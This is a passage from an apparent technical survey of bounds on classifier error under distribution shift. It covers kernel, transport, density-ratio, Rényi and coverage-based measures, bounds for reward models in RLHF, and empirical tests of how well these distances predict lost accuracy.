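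MMD is also far easier to estimate. The kernel maps each input to a vector, and MMD is the distance between the average source vector and the average target vector. If k never exceeds 1, a variance calculation shows that the average over N draws is typically within 1/√N of the true average, regardless of dimension. With 100,000 draws, that is about 0.003.

The drawback is the norm of g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a function with norm 1 can change between x and x′ by at most √(k(x,x) + k(x′,x′) − 2k(x,x′)). For the Gaussian kernel, this is about the distance between x and x′ divided by σ when they are close. Functions in the Gaussian kernel's space are therefore continuous, which excludes the 0-1 loss, and steep functions have a large norm.

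In the shifted Gaussian example for a 224 by 224 image, two source inputs are typically 549 apart, so 549 is a natural choice for σ. MMD is then about 0.055. But a loss that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.5 has a norm of at least 549/0.5, or about 1,100, so the product of the norm and MMD is at least about 60. A much narrower kernel would make MMD almost zero here but the norm extremely large. Using a kernel on the first coordinate alone would solve the problem, but this requires knowing which coordinate matters.

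Redko and colleagues assume that both the classifier and the labelling rule lie in the kernel's space with a norm of at most 1. But they also define classifiers as functions that output only 0 or 1. If the kernel is continuous, its space excludes any such function that switches between 0 and 1 along a continuous path of inputs. Their final bound adds λ and a sampling-error term that seems not to depend on the dimension. However, the bound holds only above a minimum sample size, which is more than 4 × 10^15 times an unspecified constant at 95% confidence in 10 dimensions.

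### Concept shift when the supports differ

A Lipschitz assumption on the whole loss obscures how the labels change between S and T. Chen and Xia treat this change separately. They need a new definition of concept shift because the usual label-change term can be undefined when S and T have different supports.

Chen and Xia instead compare the rules on pairs of inputs (x_S, x_T) matched by the coupling that moves S onto T. They define concept shift as the average distance between the labels at x_S and x_T, or the average W₁ distance between the two label distributions if labels are random. If the source and target photographs differ only in one pixel, which is red in the source and yellow in the target, the coupling pairs each photograph with its copy in the other colour. Concept shift is then zero if the labels stay the same and as large as possible if they swap.

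The optimal coupling may not be unique, however. If the source points of the earlier quadrant example are at the upper-left and lower-right corners of a square, and the target points are at the other two, moving the source points horizontally covers the same distance as moving them vertically. When only the upper corners have label 1, the vertical plan changes every label, while the horizontal plan changes none.

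Entropic optimal transport settles such ties. It adds a penalty to the cost,

W_β(S, T) = smallest value of: average distance + β × KL(coupling || independent pairs)

and for any positive β the best coupling is unique. In the square it uses all four pairs equally, so concept shift is 0.5. The penalty spreads the coupling out, so even identical distributions get a positive distance. Chen and Xia therefore recommend a small β.

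Their bound follows from the pairing. Let the classifier h be L_h-Lipschitz, and suppose the loss changes by at most L_y per unit of change in the label and L_out per unit of change in the classifier's output. Between the two members of a pair, the loss then changes by at most L_y times the distance between the labels plus L_h × L_out times the distance between the inputs. Averaging over pairs gives

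target loss ≤ source loss + L_h × L_out × W_β(S, T) + L_y × concept shift

This bound holds for both regression and classification, for random labels, and for distributions that don't overlap. It contains no λ. When the loss is the absolute difference between label and output, L_y and L_out are both 1. For cross-entropy with outputs kept between 0.01 and 0.99, L_out is 100.

Concept shift in this sense can be positive even when the same rule labels inputs from both distributions. In the shifted Gaussian example, a coupling that pairs each input with its shifted copy moves some inputs across the true threshold, so 3.9% of pairs have different labels.

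### The DataShifts estimates

Chen and Xia estimate both terms with an algorithm called DataShifts. To remove the bias from the transport distance, they split each sample in half and calculate four distances: two between a source half and a target half, one between the two source halves, and one between the two target halves. Then

estimate² = | average of the two squared source–target distances − average of the two squared within-sample distances |

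The shifted Gaussian image example shows why this can work. The typical distance is 548.7 between two source inputs and 550.1 between a source and a target input, so the shift barely changes the uncorrected estimate. The squares of these distances differ by about 1,505, and the square root of that difference is 38.8, the correct answer. In the example on PyPI's *DataShifts* page, with 200 coordinates and a true shift of 10, the software's estimate is 9.96.

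Both of these shift a whole normal distribution in one direction, as do the simulations that Chen and Xia use to show that the estimator is accurate. It can fail on other shifts. If T multiplies every coordinate by 1.1 instead of adding 0.1, the true W₁ is again 38.8. But the average squared distance between a source and a target input is 2.21d, which is exactly the average of 2d within the source and 2.42d within the target. These terms nearly cancel, so at realistic sample sizes the estimate is only a few units, and a bound that uses it could be too low.

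Chen and Xia prove that, for β = 0, the estimate converges to the true distance. Their proof relies on the same theorem about samples as Redko and colleagues' proof, and it has the same kind of hidden minimum sample size. For an accuracy of 0.1 with the 128-dimensional representation in one of Chen and Xia's experiments, that minimum is more than 10^130 times a constant.

The estimate of concept shift has a different bias. It compares individual labels, so it counts random variation in them as shift. In the PyPI example, the labels are pure noise with the same distribution in both samples, so the true concept shift is 0, but the estimate is 1.26. Chen and Xia prove that the bias is at most the sum of the two domains' unavoidable root-mean-square prediction errors. In a simulation with a true concept shift of 1, the bias was 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 and 1.45 when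 the standard deviation was 2.

### Results on enzymes, digits and drawings

Chen and Xia tested the bound on three real tasks. They plotted the bounds rather than tabulating them, and emphasised how well the bounds follow the test error.

The enzyme task is to predict the temperature at which a mutated enzyme changes state, using 20 features. Chen and Xia trained a small network on 60 of the 180 enzyme families in the data and calculated a bound for each of the other 120. The bounds were just above the actual errors, and most of their size came from concept shift. An earlier version of the work, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025), used one source family and 179 targets, and its bounds were also close to the errors. Regression error isn't capped at 100%, so a bound here is trivial if it exceeds the error from always predicting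 the same temperature. Chen and Xia don't report that error, and the models generalised so badly that the bounds may well be above it.

For the two image tasks, the paper measures the shift in the network's learned representation, so h is only the final linear layer. It acknowledges that the Lipschitz constants of whole networks, such as ResNet-50 and transformers, are still hard to analyse.

ColoredMNIST is a two-class task with coloured digits. Colour mostly matches the label in the training data and mostly matches the opposite label in the hardest test domain. For that domain, the estimated covariate shift was about 0.51 and the concept shift was between 1.45 and 1.49, depending on β. The loss apparently ranges from 0 to 2, since two different labels could not otherwise be more than 1.45 apart on average. Answering 50–50 every time then gives a loss of 1, and every wrong answer has a loss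 of at least 1, so a bound of 1 or more does not limit the error rate. The concept-shift term alone exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous. This is almost unavoidable, because a classifier that relies on colour is wrong on about 90% of this domain.

The bound tracked the test error across training checkpoints. Two training methods that reduce covariate shift, one by minimising MMD, lowered both the bound and the error compared with ordinary training.

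PACS contains 9,991 images of objects in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. Chen and Xia acknowledge that the bound is "looser in magnitude" on PACS, though it still rose and fell with the test error within each run. They give no figure showing that the bound was below the trivial level.

All of these bounds also require target labels, because computing concept shift means comparing the labels of paired inputs. Anyone with those labels can measure the target error directly. DataShifts is more useful for diagnosing a failure already measured, since it estimates how much of the shift lies in the inputs and how much in the labels.

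## Density ratios, Rényi divergences and coverage

Like the TV and discrepancy bounds, the transport and kernel bounds add a distance to the source loss, so they can never fall below that distance, however accurate the classifier is on the source. Bounds built on the density ratio can instead multiply the source error by a factor, in which case they shrink to zero as the source error does.

### Importance weighting

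In the cats-and-dogs example, photographs with a yellow pixel make up 1% of the source and 50% of the target, so each one should count 50 times when source data stand in for target data. The density ratio r(x) supplies this weight. If the labelling rule stays the same and S can produce everything that T can,

target error = average over S of r(x) × (1 if h is wrong at x, 0 if it is right)

Because this is an equation rather than a bound, it gives different errors for classifiers that TV and KL cannot distinguish. The classifier that is wrong exactly on yellow pixels has an out-of-distribution error of 1% × 50 = 50%, while the one that is wrong on a random 1% of photographs has an error of 1%, because the weights average 1.

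With n labelled source inputs, the average of the weighted mistakes is an unbiased estimate of the target error. Its variance is at most the average of r² over S, divided by n. Since r averages 1 under S, the average of r² is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. In the shifted Gaussian example each coordinate multiplies this quantity by e^0.01, so

1 + χ² = e^(0.01d)

which is 2.7 at 100 coordinates and about 22,000 at 1,000. With 100,000 labelled source inputs, the standard error of the estimate is 0.11 percentage points at 100 coordinates. At 1,000 coordinates it is about 10 points, twice the error rate itself. As in Landesberg and Narayan's simulated texts, the irrelevant parts of the input cause the noise: weighting by the first coordinate alone would keep the standard error at 0.07 points for every d.

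The weights are usually unknown as well. In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) split the error of a weighted estimate into sampling noise, which gets much worse when a few inputs carry most of the weight, and a bias from using a learned ratio in place of the true one. No amount of labelled source data removes this bias, but for 0-1 loss it is at most the average absolute error of the learned ratio over S. They train a network to output the ratio, force its average over the source to be 1, and penalise large squared weights. In their pre-registered tests, this lowered the target error compared with unweighted training, but the accompanying guarantee failed once, which they attribute to label shift, a change that the covariate-shift assumption rules out.

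### A bound that shrinks with the source error

The weighting equation also gives a bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Applied to r(x) and the indicator of a mistake, it gives

target error ≤ √( source error × (1 + χ²) )

At 100 coordinates and a source error of 5%, the chi-squared bound on target error is 37%, close to the 43% from TV and the 38% from KL. The bounds differ more when the classifier is better. At a source error of 0.01%, the TV bound is still 38%, but the data-processing bound for KL is 8.6% and the chi-squared bound is only 1.6%.

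For nearly identical distributions the formula is poor. With no shift at all it turns a source error of 5% into a bound of √0.05, or 22%. Subtracting the averages before applying Cauchy–Schwarz fixes this:

target error ≤ s + √( χ² × s(1 − s) )

where s is the source error. This version is exact for the earlier targets that put extra weight on the classifier's mistakes, and like every f-divergence bound it gives the same value to two classifiers with the same source error.

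Both versions become vacuous when 1 + χ² reaches 1/s. For a source error of 5%, that happens at about 300 coordinates. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the source error would have to be below about 10^(−654) for either bound to be non-vacuous.

### The Rényi family

Chi-squared belongs to a family of divergences that Alfréd Rényi introduced, one for each order α. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, bound the target loss with any order above 1. They define

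d_α = (average over S of r^α)^(1/(α − 1))

and use Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, to prove for 0-1 loss that

target error ≤ (d_α × source error)^((α − 1)/α)

Setting α = 2 gives the first chi-squared bound. As α grows, d_α approaches the largest density ratio, and the bound approaches that ratio times the source error. That ratio is the factor of nine in the discussion of strict overlap. As α falls towards 1, ln d_α approaches the KL divergence, but the exponent falls to zero, so the bound rises to 1 whatever the KL divergence is.

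With a higher order, the bound benefits more from a small source error but is more sensitive to rare inputs with a large density ratio. In the shifted Gaussian example, ln d_α is 0.005αd, so the best order falls as the dimension d grows. At the table's source error of 5%, the best order is about 24 for one coordinate, 2.4 for 100 and 1.4 for 300.

| Coordinates | Order 2 | Best order | Sharper chi-squared | KL, data processing | Actual target error |
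|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 6% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 24% | 10% | 12% | 13% | 5% |
| 100 | 37% | 35% | 34% | 38% | 5% |
| 300 | 100% | 77% | 100% | 70% | 5% |

All of these bounds are vacuous once there are about 600 coordinates. Mansour and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for each order, again using a target distribution concentrated on the classifier's mistakes.

They mainly study learners with several sources. Suppose one source produces only input a, with label 0, and another produces only input b, with label 1. The first source's classifier always predicts 0 and the second's always predicts 1, so each makes no errors on its own source. On a target that mixes the two inputs equally, any fixed weighted average of the two predictions has an average loss of one half. Mansour and colleagues instead weight each classifier at each input according to how likely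 its source is to produce that input. The loss on the target then depends on d_α between the target and the nearest mixture of the sources. If the target is itself a mixture of the sources, d_α is 1 for every order, and the loss is no larger than the highest loss any classifier has on its own source, even if the target is far from each source separately. The method needs at least approximate source densities, which for images or text are as hard to obtain as the density ratio.

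### Ratios with no upper limit

The chi-squared divergence can be finite even when the density ratio is unbounded. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which S is uniform between 0 and 1 and T has density −ln x. The ratio goes to infinity near zero, but the average of its square under S is only 2, so a source error of 5% gives a bound of 32% on the error under T.

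To estimate such a ratio, they first estimate the relative ratio φ between T and a mixture of S and T. With an equal mixture, φ cannot exceed 2, so standard methods can handle it. The ordinary ratio is then r = φ/(2 − φ). Near φ = 2, small errors in φ become large errors in r. For example, φ = 1.98 gives r = 99, while φ = 1.99 gives r = 199. They therefore cap the estimate at a value that depends on the amount of unlabelled data. Their regression method reaches nearly the best possible rate if the relative ratio is smooth and the unlabelled sample grows fast enough with the labelled one.

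The theory still assumes that some moment of the ratio higher than the second is finite, and therefore that χ² is finite. This can fail for mild shifts. If S is a normal distribution with variance 1 and T has the same mean but variance 2, KL(T||S) is only 0.15 nats, and the data-processing bound limits the error on T to 21% when the error on S is 5%. But the average of r² is infinite, because T puts far more probability in the tails. Orders below 2 still give a finite d_α here. In the shifted Gaussian example, all moments are finite, but their exponential growth with d is an obstacle.

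### Reward models and the answers they score

Optimising a language model against a learned reward creates a distribution shift. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on human preferences between answers, then train a language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. The source consists of the answers used to train the reward model, and the target of those the language model produces after optimisation.

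Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error with a coverage coefficient, √(1 + χ²). For rewards between 0 and 1,

|average predicted reward − average true reward| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(mean squared error of the reward model on S)

where both averages on the left are over T. The proof is the same use of Cauchy–Schwarz. Tang and colleagues also bound the coefficient by a product of one factor for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers. The second factor is the worst value over all prompts, so a single prompt on which the new model behaves very differently can make the product useless. They acknowledge that the mean squared error is not directly observable either, because people supply preferences between answers, not true rewards.

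For long answers the coefficient, √(1 + χ²), is very large. By Jensen's inequality, 1 + χ² is at least e^KL, so the coefficient is at least e^(KL/2). With the earlier figures of 500 tokens and 0.03 nats per token, KL is 15 nats and the coefficient is at least about 1,800. The bound is then below 1 only if the reward model's root-mean-square error is below about 0.0006.

Developers commonly penalise the KL divergence from a reference model during this training, but a small KL does not keep the coefficient small. Suppose the optimised model gives one strange answer 1% of the time, the reference model gives it with probability 10^(−10), and the other answers keep their relative proportions. The KL is 0.17 nats, but the coefficient is about 1,000. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1, the bound is therefore 100, even though rewards range only from 0 to 1. But the strange answer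 can distort the average reward by at most 0.01, and the other answers are no more common than before.

### Separating out the rare inputs

It is better to deal with such answers separately. Choose a cutoff N and divide the inputs according to whether the density ratio reaches it. Where the ratio is below N, the target probability of a mistake is at most N times its source probability. Everywhere else, assume the classifier is always wrong:

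target error ≤ T(r ≥ N) + N × source error

The corresponding bound for the reward example, with N = 1, is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. In the shifted Gaussian example with 100 coordinates and a source error of 0.01%, a cutoff of 35 gives a bound of about 0.5%, compared with 1.6% from chi-squared. With 1,000 coordinates and a source error of 5%, no cutoff brings the bound below 90%, because almost every target input has a large density ratio.

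Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study the quantity T(r ≥ N) for a different purpose, and call it the coverage profile. They compare a language model with the distribution of its own training data. The data distribution takes the place of T and the trained model takes the place of S:

Cov_N = probability that an answer from the data is at least N times as likely under the data distribution as under the model

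Small values of Cov_N are good, whereas Landesberg and Narayan use "coverage" for a probability that should be large. The results about Cov_N do not bound error under distribution shift, because they do not involve a classifier trained on one data distribution and applied to another.

The motivation is best-of-N sampling, in which a model makes N attempts at a task and a scorer keeps the best one. If good answers are far more than N times rarer under the model than in the data, N attempts will probably miss them. Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile determines, up to constant factors, how far best-of-N falls short of a comparison model.

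KL is the average of the log ratio, while Cov_N is the probability that the log ratio is at least ln N. A bound on one gives a bound on the other,

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1), for N of at least e

but it is a weak one. At 15 nats, N has to exceed about nine million before the right-hand side drops below 1.

KL can be infinite even when the coverage profile is small. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of one in 10,000, and a model learns from 1,000 tosses by copying the observed frequencies. There is about a 90% chance that the data contain no heads, in which case the model gives heads a probability of zero and KL is infinite. But heads is the only outcome the model fails to cover, so Cov_N is just 0.0001 for every N. With many more tosses, heads comes up often enough for the model to estimate its probability to within a factor of 2, and Cov_N is zero for N above 2. In both cases,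 the coverage profile is at most on the order of 1/n after n tosses.

KL can also grow with the length of the answers. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter class of models with the following property. For every method of choosing a model from the class, there is a data distribution in the class for which KL is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter, where H is the number of tokens per answer and n is the number of training examples.

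Their main theorem concerns maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the training data the highest probability. It assumes that the data distribution belongs to the class of models. Let M(ε) be the number of representative models needed to match every model in the class to within ε in the log-probability of every answer. Then, for N of at least 8 and up to constant factors, with probability at least 1 − δ,

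Cov_N ≤ (1/ln N) × smallest value over ε of ( ln M(ε)/n + ε ) + ( ln M(c ln N) + ln(1/δ) )/n

where c is a fixed constant. The first term resembles a standard guarantee for KL, but without the explicit factor for answer length or for the largest possible log ratio, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term accounts for missing outcomes such as the unseen heads. It counts models only at a very coarse resolution, because a difference much smaller than ln N hardly affects whether a model covers an answer. For models with a few fixed features, the resulting bound grows only with the logarithm of H.

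The proof depends on the logarithm in the training objective. On each training answer that a model fails to cover, its log-likelihood is lower than the true distribution's by at least about ln N. The model can gain only a limited amount on the other answers, so a model with poor coverage can't have the highest likelihood. The proof doesn't use an upper limit on the losses, which is the source of KL's dependence on length.

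Chen and colleagues tested this on a graph-reasoning task. When they varied the answer length, the final KL grew in proportion to it, while the coverage profile did not change. Within a training run, KL kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. KL and coverage predicted how often a model succeeded within N attempts about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest KL therefore gave a model that did worse when allowed many attempts than picking one by a tournament, which scores each checkpoint by its worst estimated coverage against any other checkpoint.

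Like KL, the coverage profile generally can't be estimated from samples, except in distillation, where a teacher model wrote the data and the teacher's probabilities are available. The theory also assumes the same prompts in pre-training and later use. Chen and colleagues note that relaxing this assumption would add another distribution-shift coefficient.

### Ratios of errors within a class of models

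The largest density ratio equals the largest value of T(A)/S(A) over all events A. As with TV, most of those events are unrelated to the mistakes a learner could make. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) compares source and target errors only for classifiers in the hypothesis class H.

They work with excess error, which is a classifier's error minus the lowest error in H on the same distribution. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant K and every classifier in H,

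(target excess error)^ρ ≤ K × source excess error

The smallest such ρ describes the shift. When ρ is 1, the target excess error is at most K times the source excess error, so the bound uses the largest ratio of excess errors instead of the largest density ratio.

In one of the paper's examples, H contains the linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and S and T are uniform on the surfaces of two spheres centered at the origin with different radii. The spheres don't intersect, so KL is infinite. But each classifier gives all points on a ray from the origin the same label, so its error is the same on both spheres, and the exponent and K are both 1.

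The discrepancy would also be zero for the two spheres. It does worse in another example, where S is uniform between 0 and 2, T is uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct rule is a threshold at ½. Some threshold classifiers disagree with the correct rule 25 percentage points more often on the target than on the source, so an additive bound can't go below 25% even with unlimited source data. Yet no threshold has a target error more than twice its source error, so one with a source error of 1% has a target error of at most 2%.

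For the shifted Gaussian example with all linear classifiers, the worst case is again a small tilt of the true boundary. The tilted boundary disagrees with the true one on a share of source inputs proportional to the angle, and on a share of target inputs proportional to the angle times the length of the shift. The ratio K is about 4 at 1,000 coordinates, 13 at 10,000 and 49 at 150,528. It grows like √d, while 1 + χ² grows exponentially. Every linear classifier with a source error of 0.1% therefore has a target error of at most about 5% on a full-size image, where the TV, KL and chi-squared bounds are vacuous. The classifier in the running example has a source error of 5%, so its bound is about 21% at 1,000 coordinates and vacuous for the full-size image.

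Exponents above 1 describe sources with little data near the decision boundary. Suppose the target T is uniform between 0 and 1, the source S has density 2x on the same interval, and the correct threshold is 0. A threshold at t has a source error of t² and a target error of t, so ρ is 2 and a source error of 1% can mean a target error of 10%. If source and target are swapped, a source error of 1% means a target error of 0.01%. Symmetric distances such as TV and Wasserstein have the same value in both directions.

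The exponent also determines how fast learning can go. For a class of VC dimension v, with n_S labelled source examples and n_T labelled target examples, no learner can guarantee a target excess error smaller, up to constants, than the lesser of

(v/n_S)^(1/((2 − β_S)ρ)) and (v/n_T)^(1/(2 − β_T))

where β_S and β_T describe the label noise and approach 1 as the problem gets easier. With β near 1 and ρ = 2, 10,000 source labels are worth about as much as 100 target labels. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) describes this as an effective sample size of n_S^(1/ρ). Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that a learner can match the lower bound without knowing ρ, by minimising the error on target labels among classifiers that do well on the source.

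These results assume that the best source classifier in H is also a best classifier on the target. If it is not, its excess error on the target is added to the guarantee as an extra term. In the quadrant example, the classifier "left half" has no source error and is wrong on every target input, so no finite exponent exists. As with the joint error λ, unlabelled data can't show whether a problem is of this kind. One version of the exponent uses only unlabelled inputs and measures disagreement with the best source classifier, but it can bound target error only under the same assumption.

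### Source data near each target input

For regression without a fixed class of models, Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, measure how much source data lies close to each target input. Their learner predicts the value at x by averaging the labels of all training examples within a distance w. If few source examples fall in that ball, the average is noisy. Averaging the inverse probability of the ball over target inputs gives their measure:

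ρ_w(S, T) = average over T of 1 / S(ball of radius w around x)

They call it a similarity measure, although larger values mean a harder shift. If the true function changes by at most L times the distance between inputs, the expected squared error from n source examples is, up to a constant, at most

L²w² + (largest squared value of the function + noise variance) × ρ_w(S, T) / n

A larger radius increases the first term and reduces the second. The measure can be finite when KL is infinite. For example, with the two cameras' even and odd brightness levels, any ball around a target input contains source data if it is wide enough to reach the next level. Smaller balls contain none, so the radius, and with it the first term, can't shrink to zero.

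Pathak and colleagues compare their measure with an older transfer exponent by Kpotufe and Martinet, which also uses balls and is not the exponent of Hanneke and Kpotufe. The older exponent depends on the worst target input, while the new measure averages over all of them. If the target is uniform and the source has density 2x, source data are scarce only near zero. The older exponent then gives a squared error of order n^(−1/2), while the new measure gives n^(−2/3) up to a logarithmic factor, which is the rate without any shift. With a million examples, these are 10^(−3) and 10^(−4), ignoring constants. Chi-squared is infinite in this example. Pathak and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their rates for all pairs of distributions on an interval for which the new measure grows equally fast as w shrinks.

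High dimension is a problem even without a shift. On a cube with k coordinates, the measure grows like w^(−k) as w shrinks, and the squared error falls like n^(−2/(2 + k)). With 50 coordinates, halving the squared error takes about 67 million times as much data. The rate is this slow because the function is assumed only to be smooth, which leaves far more candidates than a class of linear rules does.

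If the inputs have no upper limit, both ball-based measures are infinite. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) replaces them with a transfer function, the average over T of the source density raised to the power −γ. This average becomes infinite once γ passes a threshold, γ*. With source data alone and a function as smooth as before, the squared error falls roughly like n^(−γ*) or n^(−2/(2 + k)), whichever is slower. For example, let S and T be exponential distributions with means 1 and 2. The density ratio is unbounded and χ² is infinite, but γ* is ½, so the squared error still falls roughly like n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−2/3) without a shift.

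Zamolodtchikov also finds cases in which using source and target labels together gives a faster rate than using the better of the two alone. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's setting, a learner loses only a constant factor by ignoring one of them. The theorems assume that the probability of a small ball stays proportional to the density at its centre throughout the distribution. Exponential and heavier tails satisfy this condition but Gaussian tails do not, so the results don't cover the shifted Gaussian example.

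## What the bounds give on real datasets

On real datasets, we can check whether a bound based on these distances falls below the trivial level and so guarantees something. We can also check whether the distance is larger for more harmful shifts, which would make it a useful warning even if the bound is vacuous.

A measure that ranks shifts correctly may not give an informative bound, and vice versa. Suppose three shifts raise a classifier's error from 10% to 11%, 12% and 15%, and have a TV of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. TV ranks the shifts in the correct order of error, but the bound is at least 100% for all of them. A bound of 30% for each shift would be informative but couldn't rank them.

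### Bounds for neural networks

For a long time, hardly anyone calculated the values of these bounds for neural networks. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 papers with bounds on target error and found none that reported the value of its whole bound. Most of the bounds contain the joint error or a similar term that requires target labels. Many also require a search over every network in a class, which is intractable.

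They calculated four PAC-Bayes bounds themselves. The first adds a measure of how much the disagreement between pairs of networks changes from one distribution to the other. The second multiplies the source errors by the largest density ratio, the third weights each source error by its own density ratio, and the fourth adds the MMD.

Their two tasks were deliberately easy for the theory, with pure covariate shift and a largest density ratio of about 11. In the first, a network distinguishes the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The images come from MNIST and MNIST-M, which blends the same digits with patches of photographs. In the source, 1/12 of the zeros come from MNIST-M, and this share rises by 1/12 with each digit. The target is the remaining images. In the second task, the network recognises chest X-rays labelled "no finding". The source is one hospital collection, CheXpert, plus a fifth of another,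 ChestX-ray14, and the target is the rest of ChestX-ray14. Without that fifth, source and target would probably have no images in common, and the two bounds that use the density ratio would not apply.

Breitholtz and Johansson also assumed that the density ratios were known exactly, which is realistic only because they had mixed the data themselves. Even so, all four bounds exceeded 1 on both tasks when the prior over networks did not depend on the data. The importance-weighted bound shows why:

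target error ≤ (weighted source error) / γ + 11 × ( KL(posterior||prior) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)m )

Here m is the number of labelled source images and γ is any number between 0 and 1. With 50,000 images, γ = ½ and a KL of 2,500 nats between posterior and prior, the last term is 1.10, compared with 0.10 without the factor of 11. The shift thus multiplies the finite-sample penalty, which is already large for neural networks.

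To bring the posterior closer to the prior, they trained a network briefly on part of the source data and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then continued training on all the source data, centred the posterior on the final weights, and calculated the bounds on the source data that had not been used for the prior. The posterior was now much closer to the prior, and some of the bounds fell below 1. The additive bound was the tightest on both tasks, but one of its terms requires target labels. The importance-weighted bound was nearly as tight, and was the tightest of those that need no target labels. The multiplicative bound was looser because it multiplies every error by 11, including errors on images that are rarer in the target. The MMD between the raw images was large and the same for every network, so training could not reduce it.

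If no image could come from both collections, the mixing proportions also determine the TV, which is about 0.42 for the digits and 0.91 for the X-rays. A network with a source error of 5% would therefore have a TV bound of 47% on the digits and 96% on the X-rays, even though the largest density ratio is the same for both.

These non-vacuous bounds apply to a network drawn at random from the posterior, not to one fixed network, and they were usually not at their lowest when the target error was lowest. They also depend on overlap, which many standard benchmarks lack. The critic bounds that Rosenfeld and Garg tested on 11 image datasets replace the overlap requirement with an assumption about the target labels.

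### Distances as predictors of lost accuracy

The second question has been studied for longer, especially in language processing. In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) compared 12 distances on about 130 pairs of source and target. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to label parts of speech, find names or classify the sentiment of reviews, and measured how much its performance dropped on other kinds of text. The table gives the correlation between that drop and some of the distances. The proxy A-distance is the one calculated from the error of a trained domain discriminator.

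| Distance | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD, four kernels | 0.24 to 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.50 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Cosine | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No distance was best on all three tasks, and KL did surprisingly well. This KL was computed between word frequencies, over the 10,000 most common words, but a bound on the error needs the KL between whole texts. Picking a random word from a text is a way of processing it, so for texts of equal length, the data-processing inequality implies that the word-frequency KL is no larger than the whole-text KL. The word-frequency KL ignores word order and doesn't grow with text length, which probably helps it rank shifts. But for the same reasons, the true error can exceed a bound computed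 from it.

Later results were less encouraging. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) correlated the Jensen–Shannon divergence with drops in performance on seven language tasks. For fine-tuned models, the correlation with the drop in performance from source to target was 0.43 and 0.53 on two tasks and between −0.02 and 0.09 on the other five. For models that had seen only a few examples, it was no higher than 0.20 on any task.

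One reason is that some domains are harder than others for every model. On those five tasks, the drop in score from source to target had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the difference between the scores models reach when trained and tested within each domain. The divergence was usually a somewhat better predictor of how far a model fell short of one trained on the target domain. But the theory bounds the difference between target and source error, which depends partly on how hard the target is.

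In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 networks on rotated digits and on two collections of photographs and drawings, always leaving out some environments for testing, such as digits at an unseen angle. They then estimated the bounds of Ben-David and colleagues on each network's learned features, using target labels to estimate the joint error λ. Where the bounds were loose, the cause was the distance between source and target, which was large because a classifier could easily tell the two apart. The joint error was small, since a single classifier could do well on both.

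A tighter bound did not necessarily predict the target error better. One version, based on the HΔH-divergence, was nearly tight on the rotated digits, but its rank correlation with the target error was 0.42 there and 0.57 on VLCS, one of the photograph collections. Most of the predictive power came from λ, which can't be computed without target labels. Leaving λ out reduced this bound's correlation, averaged over all test environments, from 0.50 to 0.14.

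Vedantam and colleagues ranked different networks within the same test environment, so their correlations show which network performs best under a given shift, not which shift is worst. They also combined each distance with the source error, first using one formula for all environments and then fitting a separate formula for each.

| Predictor | Alone | With source error, one formula | With source error, separate formulas |
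|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.71 | – | – |
| H-divergence | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| HΔH-divergence | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Entropy of predictions on the target | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

MMD improved the ranking when each environment had its own formula, but when all environments shared one, the ranking was worse than with the source error alone. MMD is apparently informative, but its scale changes from one environment to the next. This doesn't affect a ranking within one environment, but a bound depends on the scale, and fitting it requires target labels. The entropy of a network's predictions, which is high when the network is unsure, was the best single predictor overall, though the source error predicted better on the two photograph collections.

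The best predictor also depends on the kind of shift. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues calculated many measures from source data alone and tested whether they could rank networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Measures that ranked networks well on clean images did not reliably do so on corrupted ones. When the task was to pick the network with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images, the leading measures included how sharply the loss rises when the weights change and how strongly the network reacts to changes in the input, though the results varied with the architecture. Nakai and colleagues point out that a network can have a small gap by being less accurate on both the training images and the corrupted ones.

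### Total variation and generated images

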